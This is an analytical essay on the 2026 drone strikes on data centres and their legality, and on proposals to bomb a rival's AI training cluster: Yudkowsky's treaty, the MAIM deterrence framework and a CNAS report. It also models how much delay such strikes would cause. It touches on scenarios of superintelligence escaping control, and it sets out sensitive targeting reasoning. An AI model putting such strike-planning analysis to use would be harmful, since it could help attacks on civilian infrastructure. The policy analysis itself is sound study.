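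The attackers' aims were not limited either. Russia and Ukraine had spent the year extending their drone campaigns from power stations and refineries to ports, merchant ships and warehouses, and then to data centres. After the Sberbank strike, Fire Point, a Ukrainian defence company, posted "You didn't think it would stop with just Yandex, did you?" Iran struck several Amazon sites, struck again in Bahrain and then threatened Stargate. None of the three countries told the other side that it wanted to destroy only one building.

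A counterproliferation strike is also meant to prevent a dangerous capability. Martin thinks the Yandex strikes will barely affect the global race to develop AI, because Russia is well behind the United States and China. The Gulf sites sold cloud services to banks and other businesses. Writers who propose strikes on a rival's AI project have in mind a site that may be about to produce something decisive, and nobody has suggested that about the sites hit in 2026.

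### Whether a data centre is a lawful target

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions allows attacks only on military objectives. A building counts as one only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia, Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain are parties to the protocol. Iran signed but never ratified it, though most lawyers regard the definition as customary law that binds every state.

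A commercial data centre is civilian by nature, so legal arguments about striking one usually concern its use. If an army runs its software or keeps its records there, the building can become a military objective even when most of the customers are civilians. Amazon is one of four companies that have held a large cloud contract with the Pentagon since 2022, which makes military use of its Gulf sites possible but does not show what was running in a particular building in March. Iran's list of 18 firms is weak evidence on this point, because Iran chose the companies for their American links and not for what each site did. The UAE's hosting of American forces may bear on whether Iran could lawfully use force on Emirati territory at all, but Iran would still have had to choose military objectives there.

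Ukraine has a better argument at Sasovo, though perhaps not for hitting the data centre. The Yandex site stands in the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reports that it was unclear whether Ukraine meant to hit the factory or the data centre. If it was the factory, the damage to Yandex would count as incidental harm, to be weighed against the military gain. If it was the data centre, its position beside a factory would not be enough to make it a lawful target, because "location" in the protocol covers places that matter in themselves, such as a bridge or a mountain pass.

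Ukrainian analysts also argue that such strikes complicate the work of the Russian state and its companies and weaken the digital systems behind its military command. If there is evidence for the second claim, the data centres contribute to military action. The first claim is closer to the American view that a state may attack whatever sustains its enemy's war effort. Many other governments and the Red Cross reject that view because it could cover most of an economy. Zelensky suggested that the strikes had also reduced Russian bot activity on social media. According to 24 Chasa's *Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, the internet company Cloudflare found that nearly all the traffic that disappeared from Yandex's search network came from programs that index web pages, and warned that less traffic does not mean that hostile operations have ended.

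Striking the Balakovo complex is harder to justify, because Sberbank had not finished it. The protocol covers an object's "purpose", meaning its intended future use, so an attacker need not wait until the military is using the site. But the attacker would need evidence of that intention, and a possible military advantage several years away is hard to call definite.

Retaliation is not a legal defence for Zelensky's "mirror-like" response. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's attacks on data centres in Kyiv cannot make Yandex a lawful target if it was not one already.

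Even when a site is a military objective, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. Under the protocol, that harm means deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. The damage to Vladimir's substations counts if Ukraine could have foreseen it, but a day without taxis or online shopping probably does not. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data counts. In the Tallinn Manual, an academic guide to the law on cyber operations, most of the experts thought that data is not an "object". On that view, the civilian records that AWS and Yandex could not recover would not count as damage. The Red Cross objects that this would leave medical files, tax records and bank accounts less protected than the same information on paper.

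## Proposals to strike a rival's AI training cluster

The data centres that drones hit in 2026 mostly ran ordinary services for banks, shops and websites. Since at least 2023, writers on AI policy have discussed a different target, the cluster where a rival may be about to train a system powerful enough to endanger other countries. Some support an attack in certain circumstances, while others only predict one. Most have in mind one of two hypothetical systems, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

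### A treaty backed by air strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it, published the best-known proposal in Time magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down the largest training runs, limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and track every AI chip sold. An international agreement would stop the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a war less than they feared the cluster, and he accepted some risk of nuclear war.

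Israel bombed Osirak because it feared what Saddam Hussein would do with a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky feared such a cluster no matter who owned it, because he expected a superintelligence to escape its makers' control and kill them too. The ban he proposed therefore covered every government and army, including those of the United States.

When readers discussed the article online, one offered the Osirak raid as a precedent. Another agreed that Israel had been right to bomb the reactor but rejected the precedent. This reader argued that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it, whereas Yudkowsky wanted countries to agree in advance to use force against others that had never joined the agreement. Governments had sometimes used force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the reader added, but they had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor.

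The objection is right about Osirak, and the comparison is even weaker than the participant said, because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it bombed Iraq, a member, in 1981. Al Kibar is a closer match because Syria was breaking its treaty obligations, but Israel acted alone there too.

The participant also claimed that no treaty allows force against a country that has not signed it, except in collective defence. This is slightly overstated, because the UN Charter lets the Security Council authorise force against any state that it finds to be threatening the peace, whatever other treaties that state has signed. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, including the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build the clusters that worried Yudkowsky.

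### From espionage to bombs

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if a state raced to build a superintelligence, rival great powers would threaten to sabotage the project. The state might use the superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, and either would threaten other states' survival. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

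The paper described steps that a worried government might take. It would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building. It could then covertly sabotage the work, so that the model came out of training worse than its makers expected. The paper compared this with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's centrifuges. If covert methods were not enough, the government might turn to open cyberattacks and then consider bombing the data centres, though the paper said this would probably be unnecessary. The last step was to threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI, which would risk a much wider war.

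The proposal includes several measures to keep this standoff stable. Governments should make the steps known to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They should discuss which AI projects they consider threatening, and let inspectors check the projects. They should put large data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should not protect their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees this as a drastic escalation.

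This last request is a lot to ask of a government. After the attacks of 2026, Ukraine said it was moving its digital infrastructure underground and the United Arab Emirates considered doing the same.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they do not advocate attacks. They think states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and that agreed steps would make those threats less dangerous. But they also recommend that governments keep their own projects open to attack. A commenter who defended the paper against its critics conceded that it could have separated its predictions from its advice more clearly.

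### Whether the threat would deter anyone

That comment was posted under *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They argue that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and offers no obvious moment for a rival to act. The rival might not see the progress, or might misjudge how dangerous it was. Even a successful attack might achieve little, because the owner could rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere. Governments also regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable, which makes the threat hard to believe.

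Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to this and other critiques. They say there is a recognisable moment to act, the "intelligence recursion", when many AI systems develop the next generation without human help. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. They also say that MAIM does not have to resemble nuclear deterrence, because its threat is to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. The attacker therefore doesn't need to be able to retaliate after being attacked, and the victim doesn't need to know who attacked.

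This answers the comparison with nuclear deterrence but not the critics' main worry, that the victim might retaliate. Both sides cite the American policy of threatening a nuclear response to some cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying exactly how destructive. Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody has taken down the American power grid, and they offer this as proof that a vague threat can deter. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018 because China would run the same risk by attacking an American AI project. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

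Hendrycks and Khoja are also too quick to dismiss the question of who carried out an attack. Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad knew which country had bombed them, and Israel told each of them, publicly or privately, what it wanted. A government that lost a cluster to an unknown attacker would not have the reassurance of knowing either, and might prepare for the worst.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, make a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government that stops its project to avoid an attack loses roughly what the attack would have destroyed, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack never comes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. The rival would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less risky methods, and if it ignored every warning, others would know what it intended.

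The Israeli record supports Rehman. Syria still started building a reactor about twenty years after Begin announced his doctrine. The threat may have persuaded Syria to hide its reactor, and similar secrecy would make MAIM fail, because governments can only threaten projects they know about.

### Delaney's odds

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney later broke the MAIM argument into three claims and estimated how likely each was. In his scenario, the United States is ahead and China is the likely attacker, although he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence at about 70 per cent. If it did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.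 If they did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney calls the three claims largely independent, but he does not need them to be. Each estimate already assumes that the earlier claims are true, so he can simply multiply them. The result is about a one-in-four chance that the MAIM argument describes what will happen. His numbers also imply a more worrying outcome, which he does not calculate, in which China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down:

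0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17

That might mean a war, or the Americans might carry on training in protected sites. Either way, a six-month delay would not have ended the race.

Cyberattacks alone could cause the delay, so neither figure is the probability of an air strike. Delaney lists six kinds of attack from least to most severe and thinks China is much less likely to use the more severe ones. Conventional missile strikes come fourth, after cyberattacks, anonymous sabotage and the frequent assassination of leading researchers, and before two uses of nuclear weapons. According to Delaney, China apparently cannot fire long-range missiles at the United States in a way that would let Americans know they were not nuclear. Israel did not have this problem, because Iraq and Syria had no reason to mistake a few fighter-bombers for a nuclear attack.

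Delaney also argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want data centres in remote places, and should not want AI companies to adopt the strictest level of cybersecurity, because China could then see less and might resort to bombing. He thinks those who prefer the race should want protected data centres, training spread over many sites and a firm American promise of severe retaliation. He does not say which he prefers, and notes that people can reasonably disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe in time.

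Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the race makes catastrophes more likely, including preventive war. If governments believe that AGI would let its owner take control of everyone else, they have a reason to go to war before a rival gets it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it that way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They give each side 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. A credible threat of sabotage could change the order by making a lone race worth less than mutual restraint. Neither side would then gain by being the first to break an agreement, though each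 would still want to race if it expected the other to. The threat can only help if nobody has to carry it out. Its potential to keep both sides to an agreement may be why they accept "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" alongside cooperation, even though they list preventive war among the dangers.

### What CNAS recommended

Most of this argument is about a Chinese attack on the United States. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which considers an American attack on China. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, assumes that AGI is close or already exists and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the two countries.

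CNAS's published summary makes nine recommendations and does not mention bombing. The fifth recommendation is to hold a "scenario exercise" on the circumstances in which Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI and the means it might use. Others are to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China about AI.

The passages about force come from press accounts that quote the body of the report. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes writes that a state could try to sabotage its rival's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls attacks with missiles and bombs the "final option" and the most dangerous. The quotations do not support the headline's call to bomb China, though Stokes does include bombing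 and recommends that the government study its options.

He went further at an online event on 3 September, saying that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

Some readers disputed the press accounts. One complained on a discussion site that the report did not contain the quotations, or even the words "bombing" and "espionage". This is true of the summary on CNAS's website, which the reader may have mistaken for the whole report. According to the summary, the full version examines the choices governments would face when one state is "on the cusp of AGI", and a passage on strikes would fit there. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* also quotes the sentence about missiles and bombs, so the sentence is probably genuine. The line that "data centers can be bombed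 with conventional munitions" is more doubtful. Azernews took it from the website Futurism, which had mixed one of Stokes's remarks at the event with its quotations from the report, as if he had written both.

CNAS's summary contains two reasons to doubt that a strike would be wise. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because a government would have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might sometimes not work. If so, the other side would have time to respond in less dangerous ways, and the case for bombing a cluster before it produced AGI would be much weaker. He also warns that AGI might arrive gradually or without anyone outside noticing. An American president might therefore have no date comparable to Osirak's startup, which Israel could roughly predict.

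William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that such a strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and that bombing data centres because of how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless.

### The reaction in China

Global Times, a newspaper in the Chinese Communist Party's press group, called the talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later ran Asia policy in the White House, and suggested that these ideas could enter official policy the same way. It complained that the mainstream American press had mostly ignored the report. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

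Global Times put "preemptive strike" in quotation marks, while 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, used the Chinese term for a preventive strike. "Preventive" is more accurate because Stokes was discussing an attack before China had AGI.

The article on 华侨网, based on South China Morning Post reporting, was also angry in tone, but it acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a government decision. The Chinese site Guancha published a nearly identical summary that called the proposal a pretext for attacking civilian infrastructure over a technology that did not yet exist.

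These articles are weak evidence of how China would respond to a strike. Global Times noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and said China would not let "this fantasy succeed", but it named no specific retaliation. Its coverage does show that a Chinese government would probably present a strike as an attack on civilian property by a country trying to hold China back. Syria could say that Israel had bombed an empty building, but Beijing would find it hard to dismiss the loss of a major data centre after Global Times had treated a mere proposal as an outrage.

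### One data centre or a whole programme

Yudkowsky's proposal most resembles the Osirak raid, which came up only in the discussion of his article. He wrote about a single rogue data centre, but his treaty would have been permanent, so its members would have had to bomb each new cluster that broke it, in any country.

Stokes writes about multiple data centres, both those that train a Chinese AGI and those that run it. The nuclear comparison he made at the event was with the policymakers who had to learn how nuclear weapons worked before they could decide what to do about them. Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and do not discuss strikes on reactors.

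Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote this three months after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and "ongoing" suggests an unfinished campaign. Like Israel's raids on the two reactors, that campaign was meant to stop a weapon before it existed. But each Israeli raid hit one nuclear site, and Israel signalled that it would go no further. A government following the MAIM steps would want its rival to know that worse would follow if the AI project continued.

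Iran also proved to be a poor example of stability. The United States and Israel were bombing it again five months after the essay appeared.

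## Whether one AI training cluster could be struck in the same narrow way

Like a reactor, a training cluster is a large, expensive building that its owner cannot move or easily hide. It also needs a great deal of power and cooling. But the Israeli raids delayed a bomb only to the extent that the programme depended on one building, and they stayed narrow only because Iraq and Syria had reasons not to fight. The United States and China do not depend on a single AI cluster in this way, though China's clusters would be harder to replace, and neither country would have the same reasons not to fight.

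### One site among many

In late November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and building permits, puts its computing equipment at 1,246 megawatts. Its peak performance equals that of about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. The 99 sites that Epoch tracks total 15.7 gigawatts, of which Colossus 2 has about 8 per cent. Its share of the world total is smaller, because Epoch's *AI data centers* estimates that the sites it tracked in September had only 44 per cent of the world's AI computing.

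Which site leads also changes quickly. On 6 November Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, ahead of Colossus 2. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A government worried about one developer would look at that developer's sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of the sites each company uses, with forecasts of later openings. Combining this list with the November figures for the largest sites gives rough shares.

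| Developer | Largest site | H100 equivalents there | Other listed sites | Largest site's share of the developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 4, three of them shared with Microsoft | 39% |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 818,000 | 4, leaving out its part of Colossus 2 | 40% |
| Meta | Prometheus | 770,000 | 4 | 50% |
| Google | Pryor (North) | 310,000 | 14 | 14% |

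These shares are approximate. Developers also use computers that Epoch does not track, and counting them would lower the percentages, while OpenAI's share would rise if it had only part of the sites it shares with Microsoft. Some of the June forecasts have already slipped. OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta would still have roughly half of its computing if it lost its largest site, and the other companies would be unaffected. When Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq had no second supplier or rival laboratory to continue the work.

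China's known sites are much smaller. The largest Chinese site on the June list, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, has about 130,000 H100 equivalents, less than a tenth of Colossus 2. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). China may have larger sites that Epoch has not found, but its computing seems to be widely scattered. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centres there in 2023, along with 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres meant for AI. Many of the 633 probably ran ordinary online services, so the other two counts are a better guide to how scattered China's AI computing is.

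The growth of training runs is the best argument that one site could still become indispensable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in late 2025 that, if the trend held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents, about 1.7 times the present capacity of Colossus 2. The June list includes only two planned sites big enough, due in November 2027 and January 2028, so a developer that needed all those chips in one place would have very few sites to choose from.

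It is uncertain whether the chips need to be in one place. In each of many thousands of training steps, each chip works on part of the data, and the chips then combine their results before the next step. Links between cities carry less data than the cables inside a building, so chips spread across cities spend more time waiting. Developers can combine results less often, but the model may then learn less well.

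There is little public evidence on training across several sites. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, a trade-press brief from 2025, calls Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". If that is right, Google's fifteen sites work partly as one cluster, and destroying the largest would remove about a seventh of its capacity. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. The claim comes from a vendor's blog, and sharing many separate jobs among cities is much easier than training one large model across them.

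A lost cluster is also quicker to replace than a reactor, at least in the United States. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch's range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. OODA Loop says SpaceXAI's predecessor built Colossus 1, an earlier and smaller site, in 122 days. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of at least a gigawatt were due to open in 2026, each with a different operator, so several American companies know how to build one.

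China would find it harder to replace a cluster because it is short of chips. Huawei, its main maker of AI chips, lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory these chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could make in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch expects the Inner Mongolian site to grow by 60,000 H100 equivalents in about fifteen months, or 4,000 a month. At that pace, replacing the 81,000 already there would take about twenty months, unless Huawei diverted chips from its other customers.

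### A run interrupted on day 60

In an attack, a developer could lose both its chips and the model training on them, which exists as a file that grows more valuable every day. To separate the two losses, suppose a training run needs 90 days on one cluster, and an attack destroys the cluster at the end of day 60. The developer has a checkpoint from that evening stored in another city, so 30 days of training remain. Assume it takes a week to move the run to new machines.

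If an equally large cluster is free, the run takes 7 + 30 = 37 more days and ends on day 97, a week late.

If the only available cluster is half the size, the remaining work takes twice as long. The run then takes 7 + 60 = 67 more days and ends on day 127, 37 days late.

If no cluster is free, the developer has to build one. If "just over a year" means 400 days, the run ends on day 60 + 400 + 30 = 490, which is a delay of 400 days. The delay would be 3.6 years at the slow end of Epoch's range and about four months at the speed Colossus 1 was built.

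Without the checkpoint, the developer would have to start again:

| What is available after the attack | Delay with the day-60 checkpoint | Delay without it |
|---|---|---|
| An equally large cluster | 7 days | 67 days |
| A cluster half the size | 37 days | 157 days |
| Nothing, and a new cluster takes 400 days | 400 days | 460 days |

The checkpoint saves the developer 60 days of work in the best case and 120 days on the half-size cluster. A developer that expects an attack would copy its checkpoints elsewhere every day, so it would lose at most one day's work, which would take two days to redo on the smaller cluster. Israel's bombs missed the French fuel at Osirak by luck, but an AI developer can deliberately keep its most valuable material elsewhere.

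The week assumed for the move may be too short. Yandex spent at least two weeks moving three small, undamaged supercomputers. Using a "free" cluster would also mean taking it from other customers, who would bear part of the harm from the attack. These corrections add weeks rather than years. Losing a cluster would resemble losing a reactor only if the developer had no spare cluster. American companies are far from that position, though a Chinese developer would be closer to it.

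With only the half-size cluster, the delay is the number of days left in the run plus the week spent moving. An attack on day 10 would delay the run by 87 days, and one on day 85 would delay it by 12. The attacker gains most by striking early, when there is the least evidence about what the model can do.

### What outsiders can see, and when they would have to act

Data centres are easy to find. Epoch works from satellite images, permits, company statements and sometimes thermal or drone images, and can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. It says about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For Colossus 2, that means a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

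It is much harder to tell from outside what a cluster is doing. Epoch notes that a data centre may be split between users and can run many jobs at once. An operator might use some chips to train a new model and the rest to answer customers' questions. Syria disguised its reactor, but once American analysts had pictures of the inside, they could think of no purpose for it except making plutonium. Pictures of the inside of a data centre would show racks of computers that a business such as a bank might also rent.

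Israel learned about Al Kibar from a stolen hard drive, and a government would probably need something similar to learn about an AI project. Delaney expects China to succeed, because he doubts American security can keep Chinese spies from following the technical work. But he thinks predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, and that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles. By contrast, inspectors could calculate how much plutonium a 25-megawatt reactor would make in a year.

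Israel wanted to strike before the reactors contained radioactive fuel, which an attack could have spread. A strike on a cluster would not spread radiation, so an attacker would not face that deadline. An attacker would still have some reason to strike before a training run ends, because afterward the developer can copy the finished weights anywhere. Israel had a similar second reason for haste, since Iraq or Syria might have removed plutonium from a working reactor. The comparison is loose, though, because running a powerful model on a large scale takes a great many chips, so destroying clusters could still limit its use after training.

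Outsiders cannot see when a training run will finish, and the finished model may be harmless. Defenders of MAIM therefore rely on a different signal, the "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems take over AI research. One defender, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's critique, writes that other governments could detect and stop this recursion.

It would be hard to tell when that had begun. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, since AI coding agents now do much of the engineering work on new AI systems. If that counts as the signal, it has already come, and no government has attacked. Delaney also describes how the United States could increase, in small steps, the size of its training runs and the computing they use, so that no single step gave China a reason to intervene.

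He answers that a vague threat can still deter, and gives the example of Russia, which is careful near NATO airspace without knowing exactly when a NATO country would shoot. This is a fair point about deterrence, but it is less helpful to a leader who has to decide whether to bomb a data centre this month or wait, as Begin had to decide about Osirak in 1981.

### Whether the victim would let the matter drop

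Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They think one of them might still take the risk if it believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, citing American willingness to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. That example is weaker support for a narrow strike than it may seem, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted, and the crisis ended in a deal.

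Some evidence suggests that the response to a strike would be restrained. Nuclear powers have avoided large direct wars with each other, and a government that lost one data centre would have strong reasons not to start one. The United States has also not said clearly how it would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance and calls its absence a "significant gap". It proposes that Washington commit to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties, to theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure. These responses are mild, but they are more plausible after theft or hacking than after a missile strike in Tennessee.

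The attacker could announce, as Begin did, that it was targeting only the one site, but the victim would have good reasons to doubt it. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack on it as a bigger escalation than the attacker intended, even if it does not mistake the missiles for nuclear ones.

The attacker's motive would add to the doubt. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by building a perfect missile defence. A government frightened enough of this to bomb a data centre might also be considering using its nuclear weapons while they still worked, and the victim would know that. James Fearon, a political scientist whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.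 If governments believe him, they have less reason to attack.

Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad could also tolerate losing their reactors. The owner of a cluster worth attacking seems unlikely to be able to do the same. The case for a strike depends on the claim that the cluster may soon give its owner power over everyone else, and an owner who believed this would not treat the loss as merely that of a building. The owner might not believe it, since Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such a government would care less about the cluster, but it would struggle to understand why anyone had bombed it and might suspect the start of a general war.

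Syria could claim that Israel had hit an empty building, but the owner of a commercial cluster could not keep up such a claim for long. A commercial cluster has employees, neighbours, customers, investors and an electricity supplier, and research institutes use satellite images to publish estimates of its progress. Yandex and Sberbank played down the damage to their data centres in 2026, but nobody could deny the attacks. A secret military cluster would leave more room for denial, particularly in China, where the press would follow the government's account.

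The victim would also have no treaty breach to hide, because no treaty limits the training of AI models. Its position would be closer to Iraq's in 1981, as the injured owner of a legal facility, but it would not be busy fighting a war against a neighbour. Domestic politics would push it to respond. Wildeford and Delaney think that an American government that negotiated under a Chinese threat might look weak and seem to give in to blackmail. If so, failing to respond to an actual attack would look even weaker.

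War elsewhere could remove some of these obstacles. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over the island. But a strike during such a war would not be narrow, and would resemble Iraq's repeated bombing of Bushehr more than Israel's raid on Osirak.

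A cluster meets one of the conditions better than a reactor does, because it contains nothing radioactive and bombing it would not poison another country's farmland. A strike would still endanger the people who work there, and it could cut off electricity and online services for many others.

### How much delay larger attacks would buy

Destroying one site would not stop the United States or China, so a determined attacker would have to consider striking many. A published simulation estimates how long such attacks would delay a country. It starts with forecasts of American and Chinese AI computing and of how quickly researchers will learn to train models more efficiently. It then assumes how much training a system such as a superintelligence would need, removes part of one country's computing, and recalculates when that country would build the system.

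The simulation can vary how much the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip factories, whether the attacks continue, and whether the victim pools what is left. It assumes that the victim keeps racing and pays for its planned data centres on the original schedule. It sets China's share of world AI computing at about 14 per cent, falling to 9 per cent by the time of the attack.

Destroying existing data centres achieves little, even if the attacker destroys 90 per cent of a country's AI computing. Suppose the country's computing doubles every seven months, as the record for computing at a single site has. The chips due to arrive in the next seven months then equal everything it already has. If it has 100 units and loses 90, it will have 110 seven months later (10 surviving and 100 new), compared with 200 without the attack.

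| Months after the attack | Without the attack | After losing 90 units | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 23 months |
| 7 | 200 | 110 | 6 months |
| 14 | 400 | 310 | 2.6 months |
| 21 | 800 | 710 | 1.2 months |

The last column shows how long the country would need, at its usual rate of growth, to close the gap. The loss stays at 90 units while everything else grows. The attacked country still does less research in the meantime, but the delay shrinks quickly as long as factories keep delivering chips.

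Attacks on chip production therefore matter more. In the simulation, the maximum delay they cause is nearly ten times as long as the delay from attacking data centres alone. They work best early, before the country has installed the chips it needs, and lose most of their effect by the time there is good evidence that its AI is dangerous. The longest delays come from attacks that continue for years and destroy most new computing capacity as it appears, which would amount to a long war.

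The overall estimate is that extensive attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. Even these delays would require an attacker to destroy several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, rather than a single facility.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and equates this to a lead of one to two years. If the United States lost nine-tenths of its computing power, it would have about as much as China has now. By that estimate, the attack would set it back one to two years before it rebuilt anything, which is at the lower end of the simulation's range.

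The victim could shorten the delay further by pooling its surviving computers. The author assumes that the government gives nine-tenths of them to the leading developer, which uses them only for research and training. This nearly cancels the effect of an attack on both data centres and chip factories. After a lighter attack, the leading developer could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

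An attack could leave the leading developer with more computing than it had before. If the developer has 25 per cent of the country's computing and the attacker destroys half of everything, the developer is left with 12.5 per cent. If the government then gives it nine-tenths of what survives, it has 45 per cent of the original total, nearly twice its share before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy more than 72 per cent of the country's computing to leave the developer worse off, because nine-tenths of the remaining 28 per cent is about 25 per cent. The true threshold would be higher still, because the developer would also stop serving customers, freeing an assumed 37 per cent of its capacity.

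Some of the assumptions probably make the delays too short. Private investors and insurers would hesitate to pay for new data centres after an attack, as the author acknowledges, and the government might not cover the whole shortfall. Pooling chips would also take time, because companies own different kinds and would resist handing them over. The simulation covers only computing, and an attacker might also harm the researchers or the power supply. The delays are also short partly because the author expects AI systems to speed up AI research. If they do not, an attack would gain more time, but there would be much less reason to attack.

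### How a struck programme would probably respond

Iraq responded to the loss of Osirak by putting its nuclear work in secret buildings under a new state office. A struck AI programme would have reasons to do much the same, and in some ways this would be easier.

The first response to an attack would probably be more secrecy. American developers now disclose a good deal through permits, announcements to investors and published research, and Epoch uses much of this information. The US government could restrict access to permits and satellite images and move the most important training runs into unmarked or underground sites. The simulation's author expects a strike to push the leading projects into hardened buildings under military or intelligence supervision.

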